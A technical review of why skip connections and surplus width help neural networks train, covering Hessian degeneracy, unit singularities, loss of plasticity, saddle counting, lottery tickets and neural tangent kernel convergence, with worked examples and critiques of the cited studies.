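A layer of a plain network computes

xₗ₊₁ = f(Wₗxₗ + bₗ₊₁)

where xₗ holds the outputs of layer l, Wₗ the weights, bₗ₊₁ the biases (a constant added to each unit's total) and f is the ReLU. A residual network adds the previous layer's outputs through skip connections:

xₗ₊₁ = f(Wₗxₗ + bₗ₊₁) + xₗ.

If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, their outputs are identical in the plain network. In the residual network, each unit also adds the output of its counterpart in the layer below, so the outputs still differ and the outgoing weights stay identifiable. Likewise, a unit whose incoming weights are all zero still passes on its counterpart's output.

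This protection depends on the units in the layer below being distinct. Orhan and Pitkow put no skip connection between the input and the first hidden layer, so two first-layer units can merge just as in a plain network. If the units above them also have matching weights, the pair stays merged all the way up. Skip connections therefore make an exact overlap much harder to reach, but not impossible.

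### Same width, different speed

Orhan and Pitkow trained plain, residual and hyper-residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, using its 20 broad categories as labels. The hyper-residual design adds to the residual one by also feeding each layer the average of fixed linear transformations of all earlier layers' outputs. Every network had 20 hidden layers of 128 units, and they ran each design 50 times. They tracked accuracy on the training images because they were studying optimisation, not generalisation.

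The hyper-residual networks learned fastest and the plain ones slowest. The order was reversed for degeneracy, estimated as the share of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues. Plain networks also had the fewest negative eigenvalues, and so the fewest directions in which the loss curves downwards.

These differences were largest early in training. Late in training, as accuracy levelled off, the networks that had been less degenerate became slightly more degenerate. Orhan and Pitkow suggest that degeneracy may help generalisation at that stage, but a simpler explanation may be that the networks had learned to classify their training images confidently. Under the usual classification loss, the curvature with respect to one category's score is p(1 − p), where p is the category's predicted probability. This curvature falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a network that classifies its training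 images confidently has many near-zero eigenvalues.

The eigenvalue shares are rough estimates. The Hessian of a network with 709,652 parameters has about 500 billion entries, so Orhan and Pitkow did not compute it in full. Instead, they multiplied it repeatedly by a random vector, which takes far less computation, to estimate the averages of the eigenvalues and of their squares, cubes and fourth powers. They then fitted these four averages with a narrow peak at zero plus a broad, lopsided curve for the tails.

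Their search allowed the tails at most 0.1% of the eigenvalues, so the peak always holds at least 99.9%, and the peaks of two architectures can differ by no more than about 710 eigenvalues. Even that small a difference may matter, since much of the early learning happens along sharply curved directions. But like any count of near-zero eigenvalues, the method can't distinguish exact zeros from small curvatures.

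They checked the ranking on ten-layer networks with only 4,852 parameters, small enough to compute every eigenvalue. Residual networks again had fewer near-zero eigenvalues and more negative ones. "Near-zero" meant within a window of size 0.2 around zero, which included curvatures of 0.05 as well as exact zeros. Sareen and colleagues give another reason not to treat the share of near-zero eigenvalues as a measure of difficulty. The zero eigenvalues that come from splitting a unit evenly leave the product of the others unchanged.

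### The best and worst runs of one architecture

The three designs differ in more than their degeneracy, so Orhan and Pitkow also trained a plain network with 30 hidden layers 100 times, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They ranked the runs by average training accuracy over 100 epochs (passes through the data) and compared the best ten with the worst ten.

The worst networks had more near-zero eigenvalues and were closer to all three kinds of singularity:

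- **Elimination:** their units had shorter incoming weight vectors.
- **Overlap:** the incoming weights of different units were more strongly correlated.
- **Linear dependence:** three patterns of activity accounted for more of the variation among the units of a layer.

The same differences appeared on two other image datasets. All 100 networks started with similarly small gradients in their early layers, so small gradients alone can't explain why some did better.

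But the comparison is correlational, and slow learning could be causing the degeneracy. Weight vectors grow and become less alike as a network learns, so a run that stalls for any reason may keep short, similar ones. Short weight vectors also weaken the signal from layer to layer, which slows learning whether or not any unit is close to elimination.

### Controls for vanishing gradients

The best-known obstacle to training deep networks is the vanishing gradient: the gradient tends to shrink as it passes back through the layers. In a chain of ten layers with one linear unit each and every weight equal to 0.1, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is 0.1⁹, or one billionth. With skip connections, each factor becomes 1.1, and the derivative is 1.1⁹, about 2.4.

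Vanishing gradients also produce degeneracy, because most of the Hessian consists of products of derivatives, so tiny derivatives make the curvature tiny too. A high share of near-zero eigenvalues in a deep plain network could therefore be a symptom of vanishing gradients rather than overlap. Orhan and Pitkow ran several experiments to separate the two causes.

**Random bias targets.** One experiment trained plain 30-layer networks with a penalty that pulled each unit's bias towards its own random target. Two units with the same incoming weights then tend to have different biases, and a positive average target keeps units from switching off. The penalty improved training accuracy over the plain network on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories, whereas an ordinary penalty that pulled every bias towards zero didn't help. The gradients of the penalised and plain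 networks were almost identical at the start of training, so the penalty must have helped in some way other than by changing the initial gradients.

The settings that worked best complicate this account. The bias targets averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, but 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Because the biases in the CIFAR-100 networks all had nearly the same target, the penalty can hardly have separated the units and probably worked by keeping them switched on.

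The residual network still did clearly better than the penalised one. Adding a single batch normalisation layer, which rescales each unit's total to a mean of zero and a variance of one over a batch, closed much of the gap.

Orhan and Pitkow tested whether skip connections help only by providing good starting weights. They subtracted the identity matrix from each starting weight matrix, which should cancel such a benefit, and found only a small loss of performance. The subtraction cancels the skip exactly in a linear network, since (W − I)x + x = Wx, but not in their networks. With biases of zero, a ReLU layer gives max(Wx − x, 0) + x, which equals max(Wx, x), so each unit's output is still at least as large as its counterpart's in the layer below. This explains why gradients in these networks didn't vanish, and it makes the experiment a weak test of the role of initialisation.

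A skip connection doesn't have to copy the previous layer. Orhan and Pitkow found that random orthogonal matrices, which mix the units but preserve vector lengths, worked slightly better than plain copying. When they made the 128 skip vectors progressively less distinct, from all perpendicular to all identical, performance fell at each stage.

Because the gradients also shrank, they built a second set of matrices whose skip vectors were correlated but whose eigenvalues all had absolute value 1, as in an orthogonal matrix. Gradients no longer vanished, and were often larger than with orthogonal matrices, but training still got worse as the correlation increased. This is their best evidence that similarity between units affects training independently of vanishing gradients.

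Matrices with the same eigenvalues can still have different singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks its inputs in different directions. Only an orthogonal matrix has singular values that all equal 1, so the correlated matrices must stretch some signals and shrink others, which could slow training by itself.

Gradients hardly vanish in a shallow network with two hidden layers of 16 units, but the residual version was still less degenerate, had larger gradients and learned slightly better.

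Orhan and Pitkow concede that removing singularities is "not the only factor" behind the success of skip connections, and that gradient size affects training even in a network without degeneracy. They also show that skip connections in deep linear networks only move the singularities away from the usual starting weights, so the benefit in these networks comes entirely from initialisation.

### Rival explanations

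*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) also tries to explain why very deep residual networks do much better than plain ones, even though careful initialisation and batch normalisation already keep gradients from vanishing or exploding. It proposes that as a plain ReLU network gets deeper, its gradients increasingly resemble white noise, so the gradient for one input reveals little about the gradient for a similar one. Skip connections greatly reduce this effect.

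Orhan and Pitkow point out that shattering needs a strongly nonlinear network, while degeneracy also occurs in linear ones, and they don't settle how much each contributes. Their experiments don't measure shattering, and the bias experiment fits both explanations, because biases near 0.91 keep more ReLUs active, which makes the network more linear and should make its gradients less noisy. Shattering worsens with depth, so the two-layer networks are the cleanest test, and skip connections helped them only slightly.

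Another explanation is conditioning, meaning how evenly the network responds to changes in different directions. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that in a linear network a skip connection of strength β shifts the spectrum of each weight matrix by β. This lowers an upper bound on the condition number of the Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian. The result fits the idea that skip connections work by keeping the layers close to the identity, though a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the condition number itself falls.

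If conditioning is what matters, a network without skip connections should train well once its starting weights are right. Several groups have come close to showing this:

- *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) adjusts the starting weights and activation functions. Image classifiers without skip connections then trained about as fast as standard residual networks, provided that the optimiser was K-FAC, which corrects for curvature.
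- *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) studies transformers, the networks behind most language models. Without skip connections, a standard transformer got stuck at a training loss of about 7.5. A modified attention mechanism made it trainable, although the paper still turns to rescaled skip connections to match a standard transformer in the same number of steps.
- *Cutting the Skip* (2026) traces the benefit of skip connections in transformers to better conditioning and recovers it through initialisation. According to *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), this gives competitive performance, but very deep transformers without skip connections remain hard to train.

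Units in these networks can still swap places, merge and switch off, so fast training doesn't require an architecture that rules out singularities. The results are compatible with a weaker version of Orhan and Pitkow's claim, in which training speed depends on distance from the singularities. Orthogonal starting weights, for example, make the units' incoming weights perpendicular, as far from overlapping as they can be.

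### A test with normalised networks

Orhan and Pitkow's networks had no normalisation apart from the single batch normalisation layer, whereas most modern networks use it throughout. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Normalization and Elimination Singularity in Neural Networks*, tested the explanation in normalised networks. Batch normalisation gives every channel (a group of units that share the same weights across an image) a mean of zero before the ReLU. Some of its values are then always positive, so the channel can't switch off for good. Layer normalisation and group normalisation rescale several channels together, so a channel with low values can end up below zero, and therefore switched off, on almost every input.

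Qiao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and normalised each channel to a mean and variance drawn at random before training. The more these means and variances differed between channels, the lower the accuracy, and in extreme cases training failed. Each channel also had a trainable scale and offset that could have exactly cancelled the random values, so all the networks could express the same functions and the differences in accuracy must come from training.

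The experiment shows that uneven channels make a network harder to train, but it doesn't show that elimination is the reason. Qiao and colleagues measured distance from the singularities by how far the targets departed from those of batch normalisation, and did not count the channels that had switched off. A wide spread of means and variances also worsens conditioning, which could explain the difficulty instead.

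### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network with random initial weights starts far from most singularities, but after training it may no longer be far from them, which matters when it has to learn a series of tasks. Networks trained on a series of tasks often lose plasticity, meaning they learn new tasks less well than a freshly initialised network of the same design. This differs from forgetting because performance on old tasks can remain intact.

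In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) attribute loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn from new data, to sets of weights that gradient descent can't leave. They prove that two kinds of set have this property whatever the data.

In the first case, some units are frozen. If the slope of a unit's activation function is zero for every input it receives, its incoming weights have zero gradient and do not change. They stay frozen only while this condition holds, and a ReLU that is off for every example of one task may switch on again when a new task brings different inputs or when earlier layers change.

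The second kind consists of cloned units, and the result is broader than earlier ones because the clones needn't have identical weights. Suppose a pair of clones in one layer feeds a pair in the next, with weights 0.3 and 0.7 into the first receiving unit and 0.7 and 0.3 into the second. Both receiving units get the same total input, since the weights into each add up to 1. The weights out of each sending unit also add up to 1, so both sending units receive the same error signal. The gradient for a weight is the sender's output times the receiver's error signal, so it is the same for all four weights. Training therefore changes them all equally, and the clones stay clones.

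The argument also applies to momentum and Adam if their internal state starts out equal across clones. Joudaki and colleagues name weight decay, which shrinks weights at every step, as a possible exception. But if it multiplies every weight by the same factor, equal sums stay equal and the clones remain.

To test the theorem, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubled the width by cloning every unit, and trained for up to 500 more epochs. Under both SGD and Adam, a cloned network with five hidden layers behaved like the original. Cloning widened its hidden layers from 128 to 256 units, giving 65,536 weights between two neighbouring layers, but training could still move those weights in only 16,384 independent directions. Normalisation didn't separate the clones either.

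In the fully connected networks, one step with random noise of relative size 0.01 was enough to start an escape from the cloned state. This noise may be larger than it sounds, because the paper's formula gives every weight a random error of 1% of the length of the whole gradient. For a million weights, these errors add up to a vector about ten times as long as the gradient. Vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, also escaped but stayed close to the cloned state.

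Ordinary training doesn't place a network exactly on a cloned set. With smooth activation functions, gradient flow that starts outside such a set can approach it but can't reach it in finite time, because two solution paths of the same equation can't merge. The practical effect depends on whether nearby weights move towards the set or away from it, which also determines how long a two-unit network stays on a plateau. Joudaki and colleagues leave a full analysis open, but their experiments suggest that the sets are often unstable.

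They then looked for frozen and cloned units in ordinary training. They split Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of small photographs, into 40 tasks of five categories and trained on each for 500 steps. As training accuracy fell from task to task, the share of frozen or cloned units rose. This happened in networks with skip connections (residual networks and vision transformers) as well as in those without. Normalisation reduced both kinds of redundancy.

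In another experiment, Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network to predict the output of a fixed one while the inputs slowly drifted. Under plain SGD, its units became more alike and its loss rose. Halfway through the five million examples, the researchers switched to continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing the least useful units with new ones, and both trends reversed. Wider networks developed more duplicate units under SGD.

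They also suggest why training leads towards these sets. Late in training on a classification task, the last hidden layer's outputs for each category converge on a single point, so many units carry only a few independent signals. This compression tends to help on the current task but leaves fewer distinct features for the next one. Pressure towards more varied features would instead freeze units, since a ReLU removes correlations best when its bias is so negative that it outputs zero for nearly every input. Their theorem covers only how an activation function changes correlations in one pass through a layer, and doesn't establish that gradient descent pushes in either direction.

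### Are dead units the cause?

Counts of dead or dormant units are a poor guide to plasticity. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that for each measure it examined, including the number of saturated units and feature rank, one can construct learning problems where the measure rises with plasticity and others where it falls. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that dormant units, feature rank and weight size each fail to explain loss of plasticity in some settings.

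ReDo periodically resets dormant units, but in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) networks trained with it finished with 62.3% of their units dormant, compared with 50.0% for networks trained without any such method. Which units are reset may matter more than how many are dormant. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), a study of teams of learning agents, found that ReDo and a similar method performed better when the usual test for dormancy was replaced with a different criterion, which the paper calls stagnation. Reactivating stagnant units also produced most of the gain from the paper's own method.

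On the competing view, plasticity depends on curvature, which dead units, duplicates and badly scaled weights can all destroy. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) derives how much curvature is needed in a network that is linear in its trainable weights. For an error component to shrink to a fraction γ of its initial size within K steps, the curvature λ in its direction must be at least about ln(1/γ)/(ηK), where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and γ = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.69 for 1,000 steps and 0.069 for 10,000. Whether a direction is too flat to be useful therefore depends on the length of training, which a fixed window around zero, like the one in Orhan and Pitkow's check, does not account for.

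If much of the error on a new task lies in directions below the threshold, the network can't learn the task in time. Prakash and colleagues found that the number of useful eigenvalues at the start of a task collapsed before performance did in ordinary nonlinear networks, too. On a series of two-category image tasks, the spectrum was still broad at task 50, but by task 300 only a few isolated eigenvalues remained.

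They compared seven training methods on three series of image tasks and a simulated walking robot whose floor friction changes. Networks lost plasticity on all four under plain training, and also under a penalty that only keeps the features varied, which suggests that low feature rank is not the whole explanation. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, failed only on the two-category tasks, and continual backpropagation failed only when the number of categories kept growing. Combining the L2 penalty with the feature penalty preserved plasticity on all four.

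The broader spectrum that comes with this success is weaker evidence than the performance, because an L2 penalty adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue of the penalised loss's Hessian, including those in directions that are useless for the new task. But on the growing-category series, the combined method also beat a network restarted from random weights at every task. The network trained with the combined method had avoided collapse from the start, and Joudaki and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether a network that has already collapsed can recover the full abilities of a fresh one.

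## How can surplus width remove obstacles to learning?

Duplicated units slow the last stretch of training, but this matters only if the network gets close to a solution, and narrow networks often don't. Martinelli and colleagues trained 100 four-unit students to copy a four-unit ReLU teacher with two inputs, and only seven reached a perfect fit. The main argument for surplus width is that it could help networks like the other 93 reach a solution.

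### Escape dimensions

Fukumizu and Amari showed that splitting a unit can turn a narrow network's minimum into a line of critical points, some or all of which are saddles. Martinelli and colleagues call each direction of negative curvature at these points an escape dimension. A surplus unit can add as many escape dimensions as it has weights, so a narrow network's bad minima generally become easier to leave as width grows.

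Their worked example uses softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU. A three-unit student learning from a four-unit teacher stops at a local minimum with a loss of about 10⁻⁴. Training then restarts from the same initial weights, but with the third unit replaced by two copies that share its outgoing weight almost equally. The four-unit network follows nearly the same path at first, and its loss levels off near the smaller network's final loss. Then the tiny difference between the copies grows until they separate, and each of the four units comes to match a different teacher unit.

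Both sides of the dispute could cite this run. The wider network slows at a plateau because two of its units coincide, which is the kind of slowness Orhan and Pitkow described. But it eventually leaves the plateau, while the narrower network never gets below that loss.

In a second example, a four-unit student is stuck in a bad minimum of a four-unit problem. Adding a fifth unit lets it escape, but it ends in another local minimum with a lower loss instead of a solution. Martinelli and colleagues also count a line as a saddle even if stretches of it are local minima, so training can still get stuck on those stretches, as in the small networks without biases described earlier.

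The extra unit removes the bad minimum, so a starting point that would have led there now leads somewhere else, even if training never passes near a saddle.

### Are wide networks easier to train because they hold more lottery tickets?

A popular explanation for the success of wide networks comes from pruning experiments. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin pruned trained networks, reset the surviving weights to their starting values and retrained the smaller networks. Many matched the accuracy of the full network. They called these small networks "winning tickets" and conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more potential winning tickets.

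Martinelli and colleagues accept the finding but reject the explanation, which assumes that one winning ticket is enough for the whole network to succeed and that a network's many tickets win or lose more or less independently.

One test of whether a winning ticket is sufficient added a fifth unit with random weights to each of the seven successful four-unit starts, then trained each combination from 30 different choices of those weights. If a winning ticket were sufficient, every run should have succeeded, but only about 65% did. The gradient for each unit depends on the error of the whole network, so the fifth unit changes what the other four learn. The fifth unit also has to end up harmless, by copying another unit or losing its influence, and nothing guarantees that it will.

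In a second test, on winning tickets from a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, they restored some of the pruned connections and chose their weights to oppose the ticket's initial gradient as strongly as possible. This lowered accuracy at nearly every level of pruning. When the restored connections had ordinary random weights instead, the tickets did as well as before or slightly better. Martinelli and colleagues reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute sufficiency. That is right for the strict claim, but the small-network experiment is more informative because real networks start with random weights, not weights chosen to oppose the gradient.

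A five-unit network contains five different groups of four units, and a seven-unit network contains 35. If half of all four-unit networks failed and the groups were independent, a seven-unit network would fail with probability 0.5³⁵, or about 3 in 100 billion. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven on a similar task, and the failure rate fell far more slowly with width than it would if the groups were independent.

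The measured rates lie between the predictions of two lottery models with fewer tickets. One counts only groups that share no units, and the other treats each unit as a separate draw that may find the feature it needs. The experiment therefore rules out the lottery with an astronomical number of tickets, but not one in which individual units are the tickets.

### Counting saddles and solutions

Şimşek and colleagues compare how many flat pieces of the loss landscape consist of solutions and how many consist of critical points inherited from narrower networks. An inherited piece arises when every student unit copies one unit of the narrower network and every unit of the narrower network is copied at least once. Four student units can copy a two-unit network in 2⁴ − 2 = 14 ways, because each student unit has two choices and two of the 16 assignments leave a unit uncopied.

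Solutions arise in the same way from copies of the teacher's units, except that some student units can contribute nothing to the output, either because their outgoing weights are zero or because several units share the same incoming weights and their outgoing weights cancel. Adding such units to a solution gives another solution, but adding them to an inherited critical point generally makes it no longer critical, so these arrangements don't increase the number of saddles.

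The formulas of Şimşek and colleagues give the following numbers for a four-unit teacher, assuming each narrower network has only one critical point, not counting reorderings of its units.

| Student units | Pieces inherited from narrower networks | Pieces made of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 24 |
| 5 | 181 | 360 |
| 6 | 603 | 3,720 |

The 24 solutions at equal width are the 4! orderings of the teacher's units. At width five, two units copy the same teacher unit in 240 pieces, and one unit is idle in 120.

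Larger teachers need more surplus width. With a ten-unit teacher, there are about 27 inherited pieces for every solution piece when the student is equally wide, and solution pieces become the majority only once the student has 13 units. Martinelli and colleagues, using the same formulas, put the crossover at about 1.5 times the teacher's width. In a deep network, the counts for each layer multiply, so a shortage or excess of solution pieces in each layer compounds with depth.

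The number of pieces doesn't give the probability of success, because it doesn't account for how large a region of starting points leads to each piece, and it includes only critical points that come from copying units. Şimşek and colleagues also exclude ReLU networks. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many of the inherited saddles hinder gradient descent.

Experimental results follow the trend the count suggests. Martinelli and colleagues trained a 30-unit network to classify handwritten digits, then trained 50 student networks at each of several widths to imitate it. Students slightly wider than the original formed two clusters, a small one with low loss and a large one with higher loss. As width increased, more students ended up in the low-loss cluster, and the loss of the other cluster fell.

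Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 ten-unit student networks to match a four-unit teacher network, using an activation function that meets the conditions of their theorem. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Every surplus unit ended either as a copy of a teacher unit or in a group with no net output. Surplus width made training succeed reliably by leading it to redundant settings, but the final approach to such settings can be slow.

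### One or two extra ReLU units

Huang and colleagues measured how much a small surplus helps in a ReLU problem known to have bad minima. They used the setting of Safran and colleagues, with perpendicular teacher units and outgoing weights fixed at 1, and gave the teacher 17 units. They tracked only the overlaps between weight vectors, as Saad and Solla did, and ran gradient flow from 10,000 random starts at each student width.

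| Where training ended | 17 student units | 18 units | 19 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| One reversed unit | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| Two reversed units | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| Three reversed units | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| Four reversed units | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The failed runs ended at a few distinct loss levels, which differ in how many student units point away from their corresponding teacher unit. A reversed unit causes a large error, and the other units change length and direction to compensate. After that, no small change lowers the loss, so the reversed unit doesn't turn back.

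Huang and colleagues placed a student in one of these traps, nudged its weights at random and let it relax. An exactly parametrised student returned to the trap, but a student with an extra, initially inactive unit drifted away after even a tiny nudge. The earlier result that ReLU networks can keep their bad minima when widened doesn't apply here because, with no biases and Gaussian inputs, any unit with nonzero weights is on for half of the inputs.

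The extra unit removed the minima with one reversed unit, but some with two or more remained. Huang and colleagues found that the extra unit plays a part in these remaining minima rather than sitting idle, so they exist only in the wider network. An analysis that starts from the narrow network's minima and splits their units would miss them.

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. The table gives success rates of 59.29% with one extra unit and 99.63% with two, but in a comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report 64.18% and 77.50% for plain gradient descent, without explaining the difference. When they also trained the outgoing weights, two extra units gave 99.48%. One extra unit therefore raises the success rate from 13% to roughly 60%, and two raise it to between 77% and nearly 100%.

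They also ran 1,000 starts per width on a 20-unit teacher. Most of the 20-unit students got stuck at the discrete loss levels, but more of the students with 21 and 22 units reached a perfect fit. *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang, 2026), the master's thesis behind this work, shows that the problem quickly gets harder with size. When student and teacher had equal width, 98.8% of students matched a six-unit teacher, 66.4% a ten-unit teacher and only 5.2% a 20-unit teacher. For a 19-unit teacher, giving the student one extra unit raised the rate from 7.4% to 44.2%, which still left most runs stuck.

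Teachers with perpendicular units and no biases are a special case. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even students twice as wide rarely matched some teachers. In the paper's own experiments, which used biases, trainable outgoing weights and a finite dataset, teachers whose units pointed in very different directions were nearly always easier to match at equal width than teachers whose units pointed in similar directions.

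Many of their failures occurred because a unit's bias pushed its kink beyond the edge of the data, which doesn't happen with unlimited Gaussian data. Such a unit is either off for every example and receives no gradient, or on for every example and acts as a linear unit. Sandbrink and colleagues reduced these failures without adding units, by training the outgoing weights faster and the biases more slowly. Some of the benefit of surplus width in small networks may therefore be available without the extra units.

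### Better-conditioned versions of the same function

Sareen and colleagues argue that surplus units can also improve the curvature at the solutions themselves. Splitting a unit automatically rescales the directions to make their curvatures more equal, which is called preconditioning.

Suppose a network fits its target exactly and has a unit with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight a. Replace it with two copies that both have the incoming weight w and each have the outgoing weight a/2. A small change in w₁, the first copy's incoming weight, now affects the output only half as much as the same change in w did, because the copy has half the outgoing weight. Changes in the wider network's four weights are therefore equivalent to these changes in the original two:

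dw = ½dw₁ + ½dw₂ and da = da₁ + da₂.

Let B be the matrix that performs this conversion, with rows (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and let H be the original Hessian. The wider network's Hessian is H′ = BᵀHB. Sareen and colleagues prove that its nonzero eigenvalues are those of HK, where K = BBᵀ. K is the diagonal matrix with entries ½ and 2, so the curvature halves for the incoming weight and doubles for the outgoing weight.

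If H is diagonal with entries 8 and 2, both curvatures become 4. The condition number falls from 4 to 1, and gradient descent can remove the error in both directions at the same speed. The full Hessian H′ has eigenvalues 4, 4, 0 and 0.

Splitting can also worsen the conditioning. If the incoming weight has curvature 2 and the outgoing weight 8, an even split changes these to 1 and 16, and the condition number rises from 4 to 16. An uneven split changes the first entry of K to the sum of the squared shares. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, that entry is 0.82, so an incoming curvature of 8 becomes 6.56 and an outgoing curvature of 2 becomes 4.

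A diagonal K generally helps most when the directions of large and small curvature line up with individual weights. Sareen and colleagues found more of this alignment in trained networks than chance would produce. They describe their theorem as an existence result. It shows that, among the many weight settings that compute the same function, a wider network has some with better curvature, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds them.

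In ReLU networks, rescaling a unit's weights can change these curvatures in the same way as an even split. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by √2 and dividing its outgoing weights by √2 also halves the first curvature and doubles the second, so an exactly parametrised ReLU network already has a solution with curvatures 4 and 4. Even splits make new curvatures possible for activation functions such as tanh, which have no rescaling symmetry.

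The effect of an even split also depends on how many incoming and outgoing weights the unit has. Sareen and colleagues state that an even split leaves the product of the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, but their formula for K gives this only when the two numbers are equal. For a unit with ten inputs and one output, K has ten entries of ½ and one of 2, so the product falls to 1/512 of its old value.

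In the example, one of the two zero eigenvalues corresponds to exchanging outgoing weight between the copies, which is harmless. The other corresponds to separating the copies. The loss grows only quartically in that direction, which makes the final approach to the minimum sublinear for smooth units. The same split can therefore speed up training to moderate precision but slow down training to very high precision.

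A slow, quartic direction can help by enlarging the region around a solution where the loss is already low. For a loss below 10⁻⁸, weights can be about 0.01 from the solution in a quartic direction, but only about 0.0001 in a quadratic one, if the coefficients are near 1. For networks with one input and one output, Sareen and colleagues use this to prove that, beyond a certain width, each extra unit raises the probability that random starting weights fall in that region. If the teacher's outgoing weights add up to 1 in absolute value and the target loss is 10⁻⁸ times the quartic coefficient, their bound applies from about 15 units. But the probability remains small, and the proof doesn't analyse the path weights take during training.

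They trained a three-unit student to copy a two-unit teacher, and the measured eigenvalues matched the eigenvalue theorem's predictions to within 0.2%. The condition number also fell with width in larger fully connected, convolutional and transformer students. They computed only the 50 largest eigenvalues for the transformers, so that comparison omits the small curvatures that matter most late in training.

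### Why very wide networks converge at a linear rate

The strongest guarantees apply to networks far wider than these. Let e be the list of the network's errors on N training examples, and let the loss be half the average squared error. Under gradient flow,

de/dt = −(1/N)Θe,

where Θ is the neural tangent kernel, an N × N matrix. Its entry for two examples is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on those examples, and it measures how much a training step on one of them changes the output on the other.

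If every eigenvalue of Θ stays at or above some λ > 0 during training, the length of e shrinks at a rate of at least λ/N, so convergence is linear. The PL condition then holds along the training path with μ = λ/N. The same bound rules out saddles and bad minima along the path, because at such points the gradient is zero but e is not, so Θe = 0 and Θ has a zero eigenvalue.

What remains is to show that Θ doesn't change much during training, and this is where width comes in. Take m units in a linear network,

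f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ)x/√m,

and train it to output 1 when x = 1. The kernel is then a single number, the sum of all the uᵢ² and vᵢ² divided by m. If it starts at 2 and the output starts at 0, gradient flow ends with a kernel of exactly 2√(1 + 1/m). That is 2.83 for one unit, 2.01 for 100 units and 2.0001 for 10,000.

The kernel barely changes in the wide network because no single weight has to change much. Each uᵢ changes by about vᵢ/(2√m), which is half a percent of vᵢ at 10,000 units, and these small changes add up to the required change in the output. The convergence theorems for nonlinear networks, including that of Liu, Zhu and Belkin, use versions of this argument. They show that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive at the start of training and that a wide enough network fits the data before that eigenvalue can shrink much.

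The argument applies only to networks that are over-parametrised in the data sense. Θ can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than the network has weights, so its smallest eigenvalue can be positive only if there are at least as many weights as training examples. Xu and Du's setting has unlimited data and can't meet this condition, so their 1/t³ rate doesn't conflict with the linear rate for very wide networks.

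Networks that converge fast in this way learn little about the features of the task. If the weights barely move, each hidden unit responds to its inputs almost exactly as it did before training. Huang and Deng call this regime "lazy" for that reason, and describe training in it as regression with a fixed kernel. In a teacher–student problem, no student unit aligns with a teacher unit, so the surplus units don't become copies of one another, and the slow directions between copies that cause the sublinear tail never form.

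A wide network can avoid lazy training and learn features if its output is divided by the width m instead of √m and the learning rate is raised to match, because each weight then moves by an amount that doesn't shrink as m grows. Huang and colleagues note that researchers have proved convergence to a global minimum in this setting too, in the limit of infinite width, but that these proofs give little guidance on how wide a real network has to be.

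## Do wider networks reach a given loss in fewer steps?

The guarantees for very wide networks don't show how much a moderate surplus of hidden units speeds up training. Sareen and colleagues measured this by training students with 8, 16, 32 and 64 hidden units to match a teacher with eight inputs, eight hidden units and eight outputs. They used a fresh batch of Gaussian inputs at every step and stopped once the mean squared error fell below 5 × 10⁻⁵. Wider students needed fewer steps, in line with their lower condition numbers. The trend held for ReLU and S-shaped units, and for SGD and Adam. Conditioning also improved with width in networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

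The comparison depends on how the learning rate changes with width. Sareen and colleagues used the maximal update parametrisation, which scales starting weights and learning rates so that training changes a layer's features by about the same amount at any width. For one hidden layer, this is the scaling that lets very wide networks avoid lazy training. They used the same base rate at every width, 0.1 for SGD and 0.01 for Adam, which may not have been the best rate for the eight-unit students.

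The condition numbers use only the 100 largest of the 64-unit student's 1,024 eigenvalues, so they probably miss the slow directions between near-duplicate units.

The other experiments point the same way:

- **Convolutional networks.** The teacher had 32 channels and had already learned to classify CIFAR-10. Students with 32 to 256 channels trained until the squared error between their outputs and the teacher's fell below 0.005, and the wider ones got there in fewer steps.
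- **Training on data without a teacher.** Conditioning improved with width when convolutional networks learned the CIFAR-10 labels directly, with a stopping loss of 0.4. Guessing at random among ten categories gives a loss of 2.3, so this is a modest target. Conditioning also improved for small networks that predicted Californian house prices from 200 examples.
- **Transformers.** The teacher had a width of 32 and the students 32, 64 or 128. Here the researchers measured the slope of the loss late in training on a plot with logarithmic axes, and it improved with width.

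The transformer result is the most direct evidence on the final approach, and it favours wider networks. But the slope over a limited stretch of training doesn't show whether the loss would later decrease only as a slow power law.

### Steps and computation

In the eight-input problem, going from 8 to 64 hidden units per layer multiplies the number of weights by 8 with one hidden layer and by 36 with three. The arithmetic per step grows by roughly the same factor, so the wide student saves computation only if it cuts the number of steps by a larger factor.

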